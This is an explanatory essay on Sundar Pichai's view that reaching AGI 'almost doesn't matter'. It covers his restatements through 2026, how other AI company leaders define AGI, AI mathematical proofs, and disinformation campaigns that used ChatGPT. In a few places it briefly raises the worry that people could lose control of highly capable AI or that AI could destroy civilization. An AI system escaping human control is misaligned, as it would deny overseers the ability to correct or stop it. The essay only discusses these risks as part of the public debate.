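# Sundar Pichai's remark that it "almost doesn't matter" whether AI has reached AGI

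## What Pichai was asked in March 2023 and what he answered

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or sort photographs. In March 2023 the journalist Casey Newton asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, whether the world was heading toward AGI and whether he wanted to build it. Pichai replied that it "almost doesn't matter" whether anyone has reached AGI, because AI systems will be capable enough to do great good and real harm either way.

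Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition of AGI than that. At Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, describe it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans and which tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to be stricter in *A Definition of AGI*. They took a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted psychologists' tests of people to cover ten abilities, worth 10% each. GPT-4, which OpenAI released about two weeks before Pichai's interview, scored 27%, with zero for on-the-spot reasoning and for storing new long-term memories. By that measure, AGI was still a long way off in March 2023. But Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that people who apply different definitions can reach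 opposite verdicts on the same system, because some are measuring performance on tasks and others the ability to replace workers or to learn new skills efficiently. For example, shortly before the interview, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. In the dispute that followed, according to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

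### Bard, ChatGPT and the pause letter

Google was under unusual pressure that spring. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI used it to build the chatbot that the public took up in large numbers in late November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft began building similar technology into its search engine, Bing. Google responded with a chatbot called Bard, but included one of Bard's wrong answers in a presentation meant to show off its abilities. The mistake contributed to a fall of nearly 8% in Alphabet's share price in a single day, which cut its market value by about $100 billion, as Liedtke (2023) reported in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, two Google vice presidents, Hsiao and Collins (2023),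 presented it as an "early experiment" running on a lightweight version of LaMDA, the company's conversational language model.

A little more than a week later, Pichai gave an interview to *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast. Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, hosts it with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times. The paper published the episode, *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on Bard…* (2023), on 31 March. According to Newton, someone at Google proposed the interview. Both hosts thought the public's response to Bard had been lukewarm, and Pichai did not really contest this. He compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars, and said that Google was holding back its stronger models until it was sure it could handle them well.

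The other piece of news was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. More than a thousand people had signed by the time of the interview, including Elon Musk and several researchers at DeepMind, which Alphabet owned. The letter set its threshold at GPT-4 rather than at AGI, and its body mentioned AGI only when referring to a statement by OpenAI.

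Pichai told the hosts the concern had merit and he was glad of the debate, but he would not commit Google to a pause. Roose suggested he could simply email his engineers. Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on, and said he saw no effective way to do it "without getting governments involved". *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), published the same day, led with that refusal.

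### Newton's question and Pichai's answer

Newton raised AGI right after the exchange about the letter. He divided people's worries about AI into short-term ones, such as chatbots that are biased or get things wrong, and long-term ones about AI destroying human civilization. As an example of the long-term worry, he cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had spoken of an AGI that might become superhuman and change the world for the worse. He then asked Pichai whether he believed that "we're headed toward AGI" and whether he wanted to build it.

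This notion of AGI assumes more than the ordinary one. A system could match people at most cognitive tasks without being superhuman, and a superhuman system would not necessarily do any damage. Newton's version combined all three ideas, so a plain yes from Pichai might have sounded like a plan to build something that could end civilization, which may be part of why he did not give one.

The venture fund Podium reposted a transcript of the episode, Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), the next day, and it includes his full answer. Pichai said it was clear to him that AI systems were going to be "very, very capable". He then concluded, "And so it almost doesn't matter whether you've reached AGI or not." The words "And so" show that he meant the remark as an inference, that the arrival of AGI matters little because the capability is coming anyway. He was not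 expressing doubt about the technology, and earlier in the interview he had called AI the most profound technology that humanity will ever work on.

Next he said what capable systems would bring, namely benefits "at a scale we have never seen before" and, potentially, "real harm". He gave one example of harm and none of benefit. Could an AI system cause disinformation at scale? Yes, he said, and as to whether such a system would be AGI, "It really doesn't matter." (The transcript has "cost disinformation", an obvious slip. Mollman, quoting the same passage, has "cause".)

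The example partly supports his point. A system that can produce convincing falsehoods in bulk is dangerous even if it cannot plan a holiday or learn a new game, and people can worry about it without first settling what AGI is. The pause letter raised the same danger in its first question to readers, which was whether to let machines fill our information channels with "propaganda and untruth". But Newton had asked about AI destroying civilization, and disinformation is much closer to the short-term worries he had set aside. If the fear is that people will lose control of a system, it is less clear that the level it has reached makes no difference. Pichai did not address that case in this answer.

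He then said that the reason to worry about safety now is that "you have to anticipate this and evolve to meet that moment". By "this" he seems to have meant very capable systems and the harm they might do, whatever they are called. It follows that a company should not put off its safety work until someone announces AGI. He did not say what that work should consist of, or how a company would know it had done enough.

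In the last part of his answer, which is the hardest to follow, Pichai said that people now take much of what AI does for granted. He recalled how big a moment it had been when Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997, and when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best players of the board game Go in 2016. "But you can't take it all for granted," he added, and he finished by saying that "this will play out differently than thinking through a moment like AGI". He seems to have expected a series of advances, each startling at first but soon ordinary, with no single day on which AGI arrives. If so, this is a second reason to think the milestone matters little, separate from the argument about capability, because there may be no clear moment when AI reaches it.

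Newton took the point to be about language, saying that people use the word "AI" only for what computers cannot do yet. He remembered the first time he searched Google Photos for dogs and it found them all. Pichai agreed, and recalled having to explain neural networks to the audience when Google launched Photos. Hendrycks and colleagues later made much the same complaint about AGI, calling it "a constantly moving goalpost".

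Pichai did not directly answer either of Newton's questions. When asked whether we are headed toward AGI, he used phrasing that allows that someone might reach it, but he did not say that anyone would. He said nothing about whether he wanted to build it, and neither host pressed him.

### Whether AI could destroy humanity

Roose did ask Pichai how likely a more advanced AI was to lead to the destruction of humanity. Pichai gave no number, but said there was "a spectrum of possibilities" and that what Roose described fell within it. He said opinion was divided on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like Bard. Some people saw them as statistical models without much power (Roose offered "fancy autocomplete"), while others saw powerful technology with new abilities emerging. Pichai said progress might hit a wall two model generations on, though he did not expect it to, or it might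 go very far within two years. Because of that uncertainty, he said, developers had to be vigilant.

Pichai drew hope from a comparison with climate change. Because both problems affect everyone and no one can make AI safe alone, he expected a collective will to deal with it to form over time. This is hard to square with his comments on the pause letter a few minutes earlier, when he treated the fact that no company can act effectively alone as a reason for Google not to stop. Roose had called this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party has reason to wait for the others. A shared danger does not by itself remove that reason to wait, and climate change is hardly an encouraging precedent. To the extent that Pichai offered a solution, it was government involvement.

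Roose found it odd that Pichai seemed to be saying both that people should be concerned about AI and that their concern made him less concerned. Pichai replied that "the way you get things wrong is by not worrying about it", because people who don't worry about something are the ones it takes by surprise. He said that he was both concerned and incredibly optimistic, and that he would "never dismiss any of the concerns". As in his AGI answer, he argued for anticipating harm early, but here he was talking about the worst case. He did not repeat here that it makes no difference how advanced the systems become.

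### The quotation and its paraphrases

Much of what people attribute to the remark comes from later retellings, which differ from it in small, easily missed ways. One difference involves the word "almost". Pichai said in general that it almost doesn't matter whether anyone has reached AGI, which leaves some room for cases where it does. He dropped "almost" only when he discussed a system that spreads disinformation. To paraphrase him as thinking AGI is simply irrelevant is to apply what he said about that example to everything.

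Pichai said that it almost doesn't matter whether AI has reached AGI. He did not say that the definition of the term is unimportant. Someone could think a precise definition useful, for instance in a contract or a law, and still hold that the dangers begin well before any system meets it. His question about the disinformation system, "Is it AGI?", is closer to being about the label, but he was asking whether a given system qualifies, and he offered no view on what the criteria should be.

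When Pichai returned to the podcast in May 2026, one of the hosts reminded him of the exchange. In the transcript, Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), the host recalls him saying that it "didn't really matter" whether anyone had reached AGI, because the systems would be very capable and "Google's strategy should be the same". The host was right about capability, but Pichai had not mentioned Google's strategy in his answer about AGI. He came closest later in the 2023 interview, when Newton asked what it was like to hear some people urging him to go faster while others warned of disaster. Pichai said, without connecting it to AGI, that Google would "be bold and ship things", but responsibly, and that it would sometimes hold things back. Fortune (2023) quoted that line a week later, in a piece complaining that he had told the public almost nothing new about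 his plans for AI in search.

The word "prepare" also dates from 2026, when Pichai told the hosts that he had only meant to stop people from thinking they did not need to "act or prepare" if AGI was ten years away. In 2023 he had used similar verbs, "anticipate" and "evolve", but he had not put a date on AGI or mentioned anyone using its distance as an excuse. In the same 2026 reply, he called progress toward AGI "inevitable", which answers the first of the two questions Newton asked in 2023.

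## Pichai's argument and how he has restated it

Pichai has never laid out his view of AGI step by step, but his interviews contain an argument with three premises:

1. AI will become very powerful whether or not it meets any definition of AGI, and probably before it does.
2. The benefits and harms of AI come from what systems can do, whatever people call them.
3. Preparing for those effects takes time.

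If all three are true, nobody should wait for AGI before starting to prepare.

This argument holds whether AGI is near, far off or impossible. Suppose a system able to do some serious harm will exist in six years, and adequate defenses take four years to build. Then the work has to start within two years, regardless of when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives with the dangerous system or after it, anyone who waits for AGI will start at least four years late. Even defenses against a danger that only AGI could pose, such as people losing control of systems as capable as they are, need to be ready when it arrives.

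Pichai's argument supports a narrower conclusion than his remark. It implies that people shouldn't wait for AGI to arrive before starting work, but not that the timing of AGI is irrelevant to what they should do or how much of it they should do first. Someone who expects machines to match people at most cognitive tasks within three years has more to prepare for than someone who expects better chatbots.

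### "Jagged" AI and a date for AGI

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai whether AGI might arrive by 2030. Fridman loosely defined AGI as expert human ability in many of the main fields people pursue. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai first offered another term, "artificial jagged intelligence", which he thought might have come from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Jagged systems do well at some hard tasks but fail at easy ones, such as counting the Rs in "strawberry". Pichai said AI was in that phase. He saw "glimpses" of AGI when a Waymo, one of Alphabet's self-driving cars, navigated a crowded San Francisco street, but he said that at other moments AGI was obviously far away.

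He then estimated that AI would "just fall short" of AGI by 2030 and get there slightly later. He noted that DeepMind's founders had talked in 2010 of a twenty-year project, so on his estimate they would miss by only a little. But he played down the forecast. Before making it he said, "I almost feel the term doesn't matter", and afterwards he stressed that "it doesn't matter what that definition is". Both times he gave the same reason, that progress by 2030 would be dramatic and people would be dealing with its good and bad consequences "in a big way".

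This goes further than the 2023 remark, which was about reaching AGI, not defining it. But the newer claim follows from the older one for the purpose he had in mind. If knowing that a system has reached AGI helps little in deciding when to prepare, then it matters little how people define AGI.

Jaggedness also helps explain why the first premise might be true, although Pichai did not spell out the connection. AGI requires breadth, so a system's weakest abilities can keep it from qualifying long after its strongest have become useful or dangerous. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so it would have fallen short of AGI however well it did on the other six. Jaggedness also makes preparation harder, because success at one difficult task doesn't reliably predict success at the next.

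Later in the conversation, Fridman asked for Pichai's "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys human civilization. Pichai gave no number but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic, because he expected all of humanity to line up against the danger at some point if it really were high. He called this "self-modulating". He had voiced a similar hope in 2023. This hope fits badly with the third premise, because people who unite only once a threat is plain have waited for a signal, which he warns against in the case of AGI. If the defenses take years to build, a late consensus might not help much.

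### What Pichai said in May 2026

In his 19 May keynote at I/O, Google's annual developer conference, Pichai said that the past year had been one of "hyper progress" and that people now wanted to see the value of AI in the products they used every day (published as *I/O 2026*, 2026). When he returned to Hard Fork the next day, one of the hosts pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said "AGI" on stage but Pichai had not. The host asked what Pichai's relationship with the term was now.

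Pichai answered by explaining his 2023 remark. Even if AGI took ten years, he said, the technology in three years would be "so much more powerful than what we have today" that AGI's distance was no excuse for inaction. This 2026 explanation is the clearest version of the argument he has given, and it includes the first and third premises with rough numbers. Unlike the 2023 answer, it could not be mistaken for indifference to the whole subject of AGI.

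One of the hosts then asked whether he was "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and that everything else should be planned around it. Pichai said he knew the technology was making "foundational progress towards AGI". He was less sure whether AGI would take three to five years or five to ten, but the pace of the past year or two made him feel that it was "on the closer side than not".

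Three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031, which includes the "slightly after 2030" he had given Fridman. So his best guess had barely changed, even though he was speaking of faster progress. The way he talked about AGI changed more. He called progress toward it inevitable and was more open about how uncertain the date was, giving an outer range that runs to 2036.

He also said that, as the head of one of the world's largest companies, with a responsibility to society, he might choose different language from other people. This makes the original remark harder to interpret. It could have come from a chief executive who doubted that AGI would ever arrive, or from one who expected it within five years and did not want to frighten anybody. Pichai asked the hosts to judge him by what Google had done, and reminded them that ten years earlier he had announced the company's own AI chips and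 data centers built around AI. Google planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that covers digital marketing. Spending on this scale is good evidence that he expects very capable AI, but much weaker evidence of whether Google is ready for the harm such AI might do.

Pichai gave a third version that month on *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. When the host, Nilay Patel, asked about timing, Pichai would not name a year but mentioned three to five years as a rough figure that people in the industry discuss, PPC Land reported. Three years from now, he said, "whether you and I call it AGI or not doesn't matter", because the technology will be very powerful and "we have to prepare for it". This version is the easiest to defend because it claims only that the name won't matter, at a stated time, to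 the decision whether to prepare. But he also told Patel that Google was working on a public definition of AGI, so he evidently thinks a definition would serve some purpose.

### Whether he relies on the label after all

An obvious objection is that Pichai's forecast of AGI slightly after 2030 is meaningful only if "AGI" has a clear definition. A different definition could move the date by years, so he seems to be relying on the term he tells people to ignore.

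Pichai's 2026 explanation mostly answers this objection. In it, he grants the ten-year figure for the sake of argument, to show that people should prepare even if AGI is that far away. If the figure were two years, the conclusion would still follow, and preparing would be more urgent. He can also use a loose term to answer a loose question without being inconsistent. A gardener can say that spring is about six weeks away without defining spring, and will still cover the seedlings whenever frost is likely.

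The reply works less well against something else Pichai said on Hard Fork. The hosts asked about Hassabis's keynote line that humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity", which Pichai took to refer to AGI arriving by about 2030. He thought it important for people who believe this to say so, because society needs to be "getting ready for it". On this view, forecasting AGI is a way to get people to prepare. The argument may not need the label "AGI", but Pichai seems to accept that the label can help persuade people, and a vague label could also mislead them about what they are preparing for.

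### Capability: mathematics in 2026

The first premise was a prediction in 2023, and by late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on it. Pichai offered some in May, when he told Hard Fork that Google's coding system Antigravity could build a simple operating system from scratch in a little over twelve hours, a job he estimated would take a person thousands of hours. The most striking evidence comes from mathematics, where it is unusually easy to tell whether a system has succeeded.

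When he spoke to Patel, Pichai acknowledged that machines were not yet making genuinely novel discoveries without human prompting, according to PPC Land. But on 20 May, within about a week of that interview, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points on a plane. This was the first time a language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. In October it released hundreds of results at once.

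Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. Most mathematicians considered it the most famous open problem in their field. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

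Many people have checked the proof, though almost nobody can have read it. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

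Whether this overturns what Pichai said in May depends on how strictly "without human prompting" is read. Alpöge did a lot of the steering. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he describes guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's October results are a better test of independence. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. A person still wrote the prompt, so Pichai's "not yet" holds on the strictest reading. But if he meant that AI could not produce important new knowledge without expert guidance,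 his claim was out of date within five months.

This supports his argument as a whole. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is very capable by any standard, and nobody had to decide whether it was AGI before using it or checking its work. Williams raises the possibility that the skill does not transfer far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. In that case, the proof is an extreme example of jaggedness and of great capability arriving well before AGI. If the skill does transfer, AGI may be close, and the period when AI is powerful but not yet general could be short. The first premise would still be true, but it would matter less, because people preparing for powerful AI and people preparing for AGI would have nearly the same deadline.

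The speed of these results also bears on the third premise. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%. When well-informed people can misjudge timing this badly, waiting for a capability to appear before preparing for it is a poor plan. However, a proof about prime numbers harms nobody, so it is evidence of what AI can do, while supporting the second premise requires evidence of what happens when people use it.

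### Harm: disinformation in 2026

Pichai named only one harm in his 2023 answer, disinformation. He returned to it with Fridman, saying that society would need an agreed way to disclose that a video was AI-generated. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that combined ChatGPT with older methods, as The Record (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

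The Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have drawn little attention.

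These cases bear out part of what Pichai said. People used a system for deception on two continents, and OpenAI could ban them without first settling whether ChatGPT was AGI. But he had spoken of disinformation *at scale*, and here the evidence is weaker. Comments are the easiest thing for a chatbot to turn out in bulk, and they did the least. The forgeries that got a response had an institution behind them, with an address and real employees. AI has made false text very cheap, but operators still have to find people who will read it and believe it. (OpenAI could report only on the campaigns it caught, so more successful ones may have gone unnoticed.)

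The second premise therefore needs a small correction. A system's capabilities limit the harm it can do, but how much harm follows also depends on who is using it, what else they have, and how other people respond. None of these factors depends on whether the system is called AGI, but they do affect what counts as preparation. Pichai gave no examples of preparation in 2023, but he gave two on Hard Fork in 2026. One was coordination with governments, so that an agency is ready if AI finds a flaw in its software. The other was SynthID, Google's tool for watermarking AI-generated content, which the company was sharing with the rest of the industry. A watermark can help show that a picture was AI-generated, but it would not have helped anyone in Latin America find out who was paying for the research center.

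## How other AI company leaders speak of AGI

Several heads of AI companies have played down AGI in words much like Pichai's, but for different purposes. Pichai wants people to prepare sooner, while others have wanted to deflate claims that it has been reached or to talk about a bigger goal. Leaders disagree even within Google. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company's AI laboratory until August 2026, has defended the term AGI.

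### Hassabis and AGI as a scientific goal

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. In May 2023, a month after Pichai's remark, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", as Bove reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023). Pichai had also predicted very capable systems but had not said how general they would be. Hassabis thought human-level AI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away".

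He gave his fullest definition at Davos in January 2026, in an interview that Kantrowitz published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. He said AGI is a system that can show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". It would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also included physical skill, in which he thought robots were still far behind athletes. He estimated that AGI was five to ten years away and thought it would probably take one or two more breakthroughs, such as getting systems to keep learning after training.

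This is a much higher bar than the one Dragan and colleagues at the same laboratory set in 2025, which was "most cognitive tasks". Hassabis has also used a looser version, telling the South African magazine Acumen that AGI could perform "almost any cognitive task that humans can". A system that could do 95% of cognitive tasks would meet the "most" standard but not the "all" standard, and because AI's abilities are uneven across tasks, closing that gap could take years.

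The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how demanding the Davos definition is. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that solving a conjecture was not enough, and that an AGI would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own. Claude helped to prove a conjecture that Riemann had made, so by this standard the proof does not settle whether AGI has arrived. Hassabis can therefore keep his position without playing down the result.

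Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do all this would be superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. Hassabis disagreed, pointing out that individual humans have done each of these things. But no individual has done all of them. A machine that equaled Einstein in physics and Mozart in music would have a wider range than anyone who has ever lived, so by Hassabis's definition the step from AGI to superintelligence may be fairly short.

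Hassabis's keynote line of May 2026 about the "foothills of the singularity" is harder to interpret, because people use "singularity" in several ways. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Hassabis told Semafor a few hours after the keynote that he had debated the line with colleagues and wanted to be "authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". He said he meant "the era that we're in", a much milder meaning than the usual one, and most of the audience could not have known that.

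In July, Hassabis wrote in an essay on X, quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". Six months earlier he had said five to ten years. He seems mainly to have become more optimistic about progress, since his definition of AGI had hardly changed. It was now "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". However, the July definition does not mention the athletic skill he had required at Davos, and dropping that requirement would also bring the date forward.

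In the same essay, Hassabis called for urgent action on AI's risks during the "precious window before AGI arrives". Unlike Pichai, he bases his case for urgency on AGI being close, so the case weakens if AGI is further off than he thinks. But his approach has the advantage of giving people a deadline, and governments in particular often do little without one.

### Whether Google has a definition

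Pichai said in May 2026 that Google was working on a public definition of AGI. A definition appeared in September, when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum for the company's researchers and outsiders. Its directors are Hassabis, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the three wrote in their launch essay that AGI has to match the brain's full range of cognitive abilities, which is essentially Hassabis's definition. But the institute warns readers not to take its essays as "Google's official view", so Pichai has not committed the company to this definition.

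*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, had already proposed a more detailed scheme, with a scale instead of a single threshold. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The paper rated ChatGPT and Bard as only "emerging". This scale suits Pichai's view better than Hassabis's definition does, because people can match their precautions to each level without waiting for a system that can do everything.

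The definition of AGI is not settled inside Google. In June 2026 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that a debate over the definition was beginning to emerge (Liang, 2026, *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*). The answer could affect what Google builds, because robots and video models are central to reaching AGI only if AGI has to understand the physical world. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that systems which model the physical world would be essential for AGI, and counted Veo, Google's video generator, as a step toward them. He also pointed out that Anthropic makes no such models. He may well be right about the science, but his definition also gives Google credit for work that some of its rivals have skipped.

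Pichai later used the term he had played down to explain a change in the company's AI leadership. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close. Pichai said the changes would speed up the company's work on AGI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

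Google had something to gain from playing AGI down in 2023. Many people thought it was trailing OpenAI, and a company that may not reach AGI first has reason to say that reaching it is unimportant. Google also makes its money from products that billions of people already use, which benefit from steady improvement whether or not AGI arrives. But this explanation fits 2026 less well. Nolan noted that in August Google's next flagship model was behind schedule and prominent researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was under pressure again, yet its leaders were talking about AGI more. Ambitious researchers may prefer to work for a company that says it is about to build AGI, so Google could have had a motive for talking either way. Its motives therefore don't tell us much about whether Pichai's argument is right.

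### OpenAI's Charter and Altman's change of emphasis

OpenAI made AGI part of its founding purpose. In its Charter, published in April 2018, it promised to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test, and it can give a different result from Hassabis's. A system that did most paid work better than people would pass even if it never produced a new theory of physics. But much paid work is physical, so a brilliant system that couldn't lift a patient or fix a roof might meet some cognitive definitions and fail the Charter's. The Charter's definition also doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most of the money.

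A month before Pichai went on *Hard Fork*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a different definition in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023). He described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. He also wrote that the first AGI would be just a point along a continuum of intelligence, which is close to Pichai's comment to Newton that there would be no single moment of arrival. Unlike Pichai, Altman still made AGI the organizing goal of his company.

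In *Reflections* (January 2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" as people had traditionally understood it, and that it was starting to aim beyond that, at superintelligence. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, CNBC asked him whether the model brought AGI any closer. Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it differently. He said that even a definition based on how much of the world's work AI can do has a problem, because the nature of work keeps changing. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's own Charter, because if AI takes over a task and people move on to others, the set of work on which AI has to outperform them changes.

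Altman then said that "it doesn't really matter", and that what counted was the continuing exponential growth in what models can do. Pichai had told Fridman nearly the same thing two months earlier, but he went on to discuss the good and bad consequences that society would have to deal with, while Altman talked about people relying on the models for more and more things. Altman has warned about AI's dangers many times elsewhere, so the difference between these answers doesn't show that he worries less than Pichai.

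By the end of 2025, Altman was telling Kantrowitz that AGI was under-defined, and that he wished everyone could agree it had "whooshed by" and the field was moving towards superintelligence. His test for superintelligence was whether a system could run a country, a large company or a big scientific laboratory better than any person, even one helped by AI. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

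At Davos, Hassabis rejected this wish to move past AGI, saying that no one should turn the term into marketing. He also asked why a company that believed AGI was near would bother with advertising, which OpenAI was planning to bring to ChatGPT. The question is reasonable, but odd coming from an executive at Google, which depends on advertising. A company might also want the revenue because it has expensive systems to build.

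OpenAI had an interest in the new emphasis. It needed to raise enormous sums, and a company that says it has nearly reached its goal needs another one to offer investors. But vagueness about AGI also had drawbacks for OpenAI, because declaring AGI carried consequences under its agreement with Microsoft. Altman is still right that people use the term inconsistently, but "superintelligence" has the same problem. If people can't agree on when a machine has matched humans, they probably won't find it much easier to agree on when it has far surpassed them.

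### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and has replaced it with a description. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he complained that the term was imprecise and had picked up science-fiction baggage and hype. He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a system with roughly these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
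- It can use text, audio, video, a keyboard and mouse, and the internet, as a person working remotely would.
- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

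He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The list is more practical than a one-line definition because people can check it item by item. By November 2026, for instance, AI had clearly proved unsolved theorems, though people could disagree about the quality of its novels. The list also includes things that most definitions of AGI leave out, such as how many copies of a system can run and how fast they work. One machine as clever as a good scientist would be useful, but a million fast copies of it could change the world, and the number of copies depends on computing power as much as on intelligence. Anyone preparing for powerful AI would want to know these details, and they would not learn them from hearing that a system had "reached AGI".

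Like Pichai, Amodei would direct attention to what systems can do, but he has kept the idea of a milestone and changed only its name, to "powerful AI". He wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that it might be as little as one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. Much of his case for urgency depends on when powerful AI might arrive, and in that respect he is closer to Hassabis than to Pichai.

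Amodei's framing also suits Anthropic. The company concentrates on language and coding, and his list requires no physical skill beyond what a model can do through a computer. A warning that such systems may be very near also makes a company known for its safety work look more necessary. Yet Amodei has at times drawn conclusions that would disadvantage Anthropic if acted on. On 12 September 2026 he said that the industry must slow down, meaning that it should space out releases of the most advanced models, not pause altogether. Legg, Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist, told the Financial Times that this was "worth considering", Constantin reported. Legg also said that it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved. Amodei could thus find common ground with Legg on what to do next despite avoiding the term AGI, which is roughly what one would expect if Pichai is right.

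### Zuckerberg's turn to superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, started talking about AGI late and did not do so for long. In January 2024 he announced that Meta's long-term vision was to build "general intelligence" and make it widely available. He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition, and that the important part was having the full range of abilities, such as reasoning and intuition. He thought people could quibble over whether the term meant human-level intelligence or something beyond it. Like Pichai, Zuckerberg was indifferent to the exact threshold, but he was explaining an ambition and drew no lesson from that indifference about when to prepare for harm.

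In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". The letter described who would control superintelligence but did not define it. He wrote that other companies wanted to direct it centrally toward automating all valuable work, while Meta wanted to give everyone a superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. In January 2026 he told investors that he looked forward to "advancing personal superintelligence" that year.

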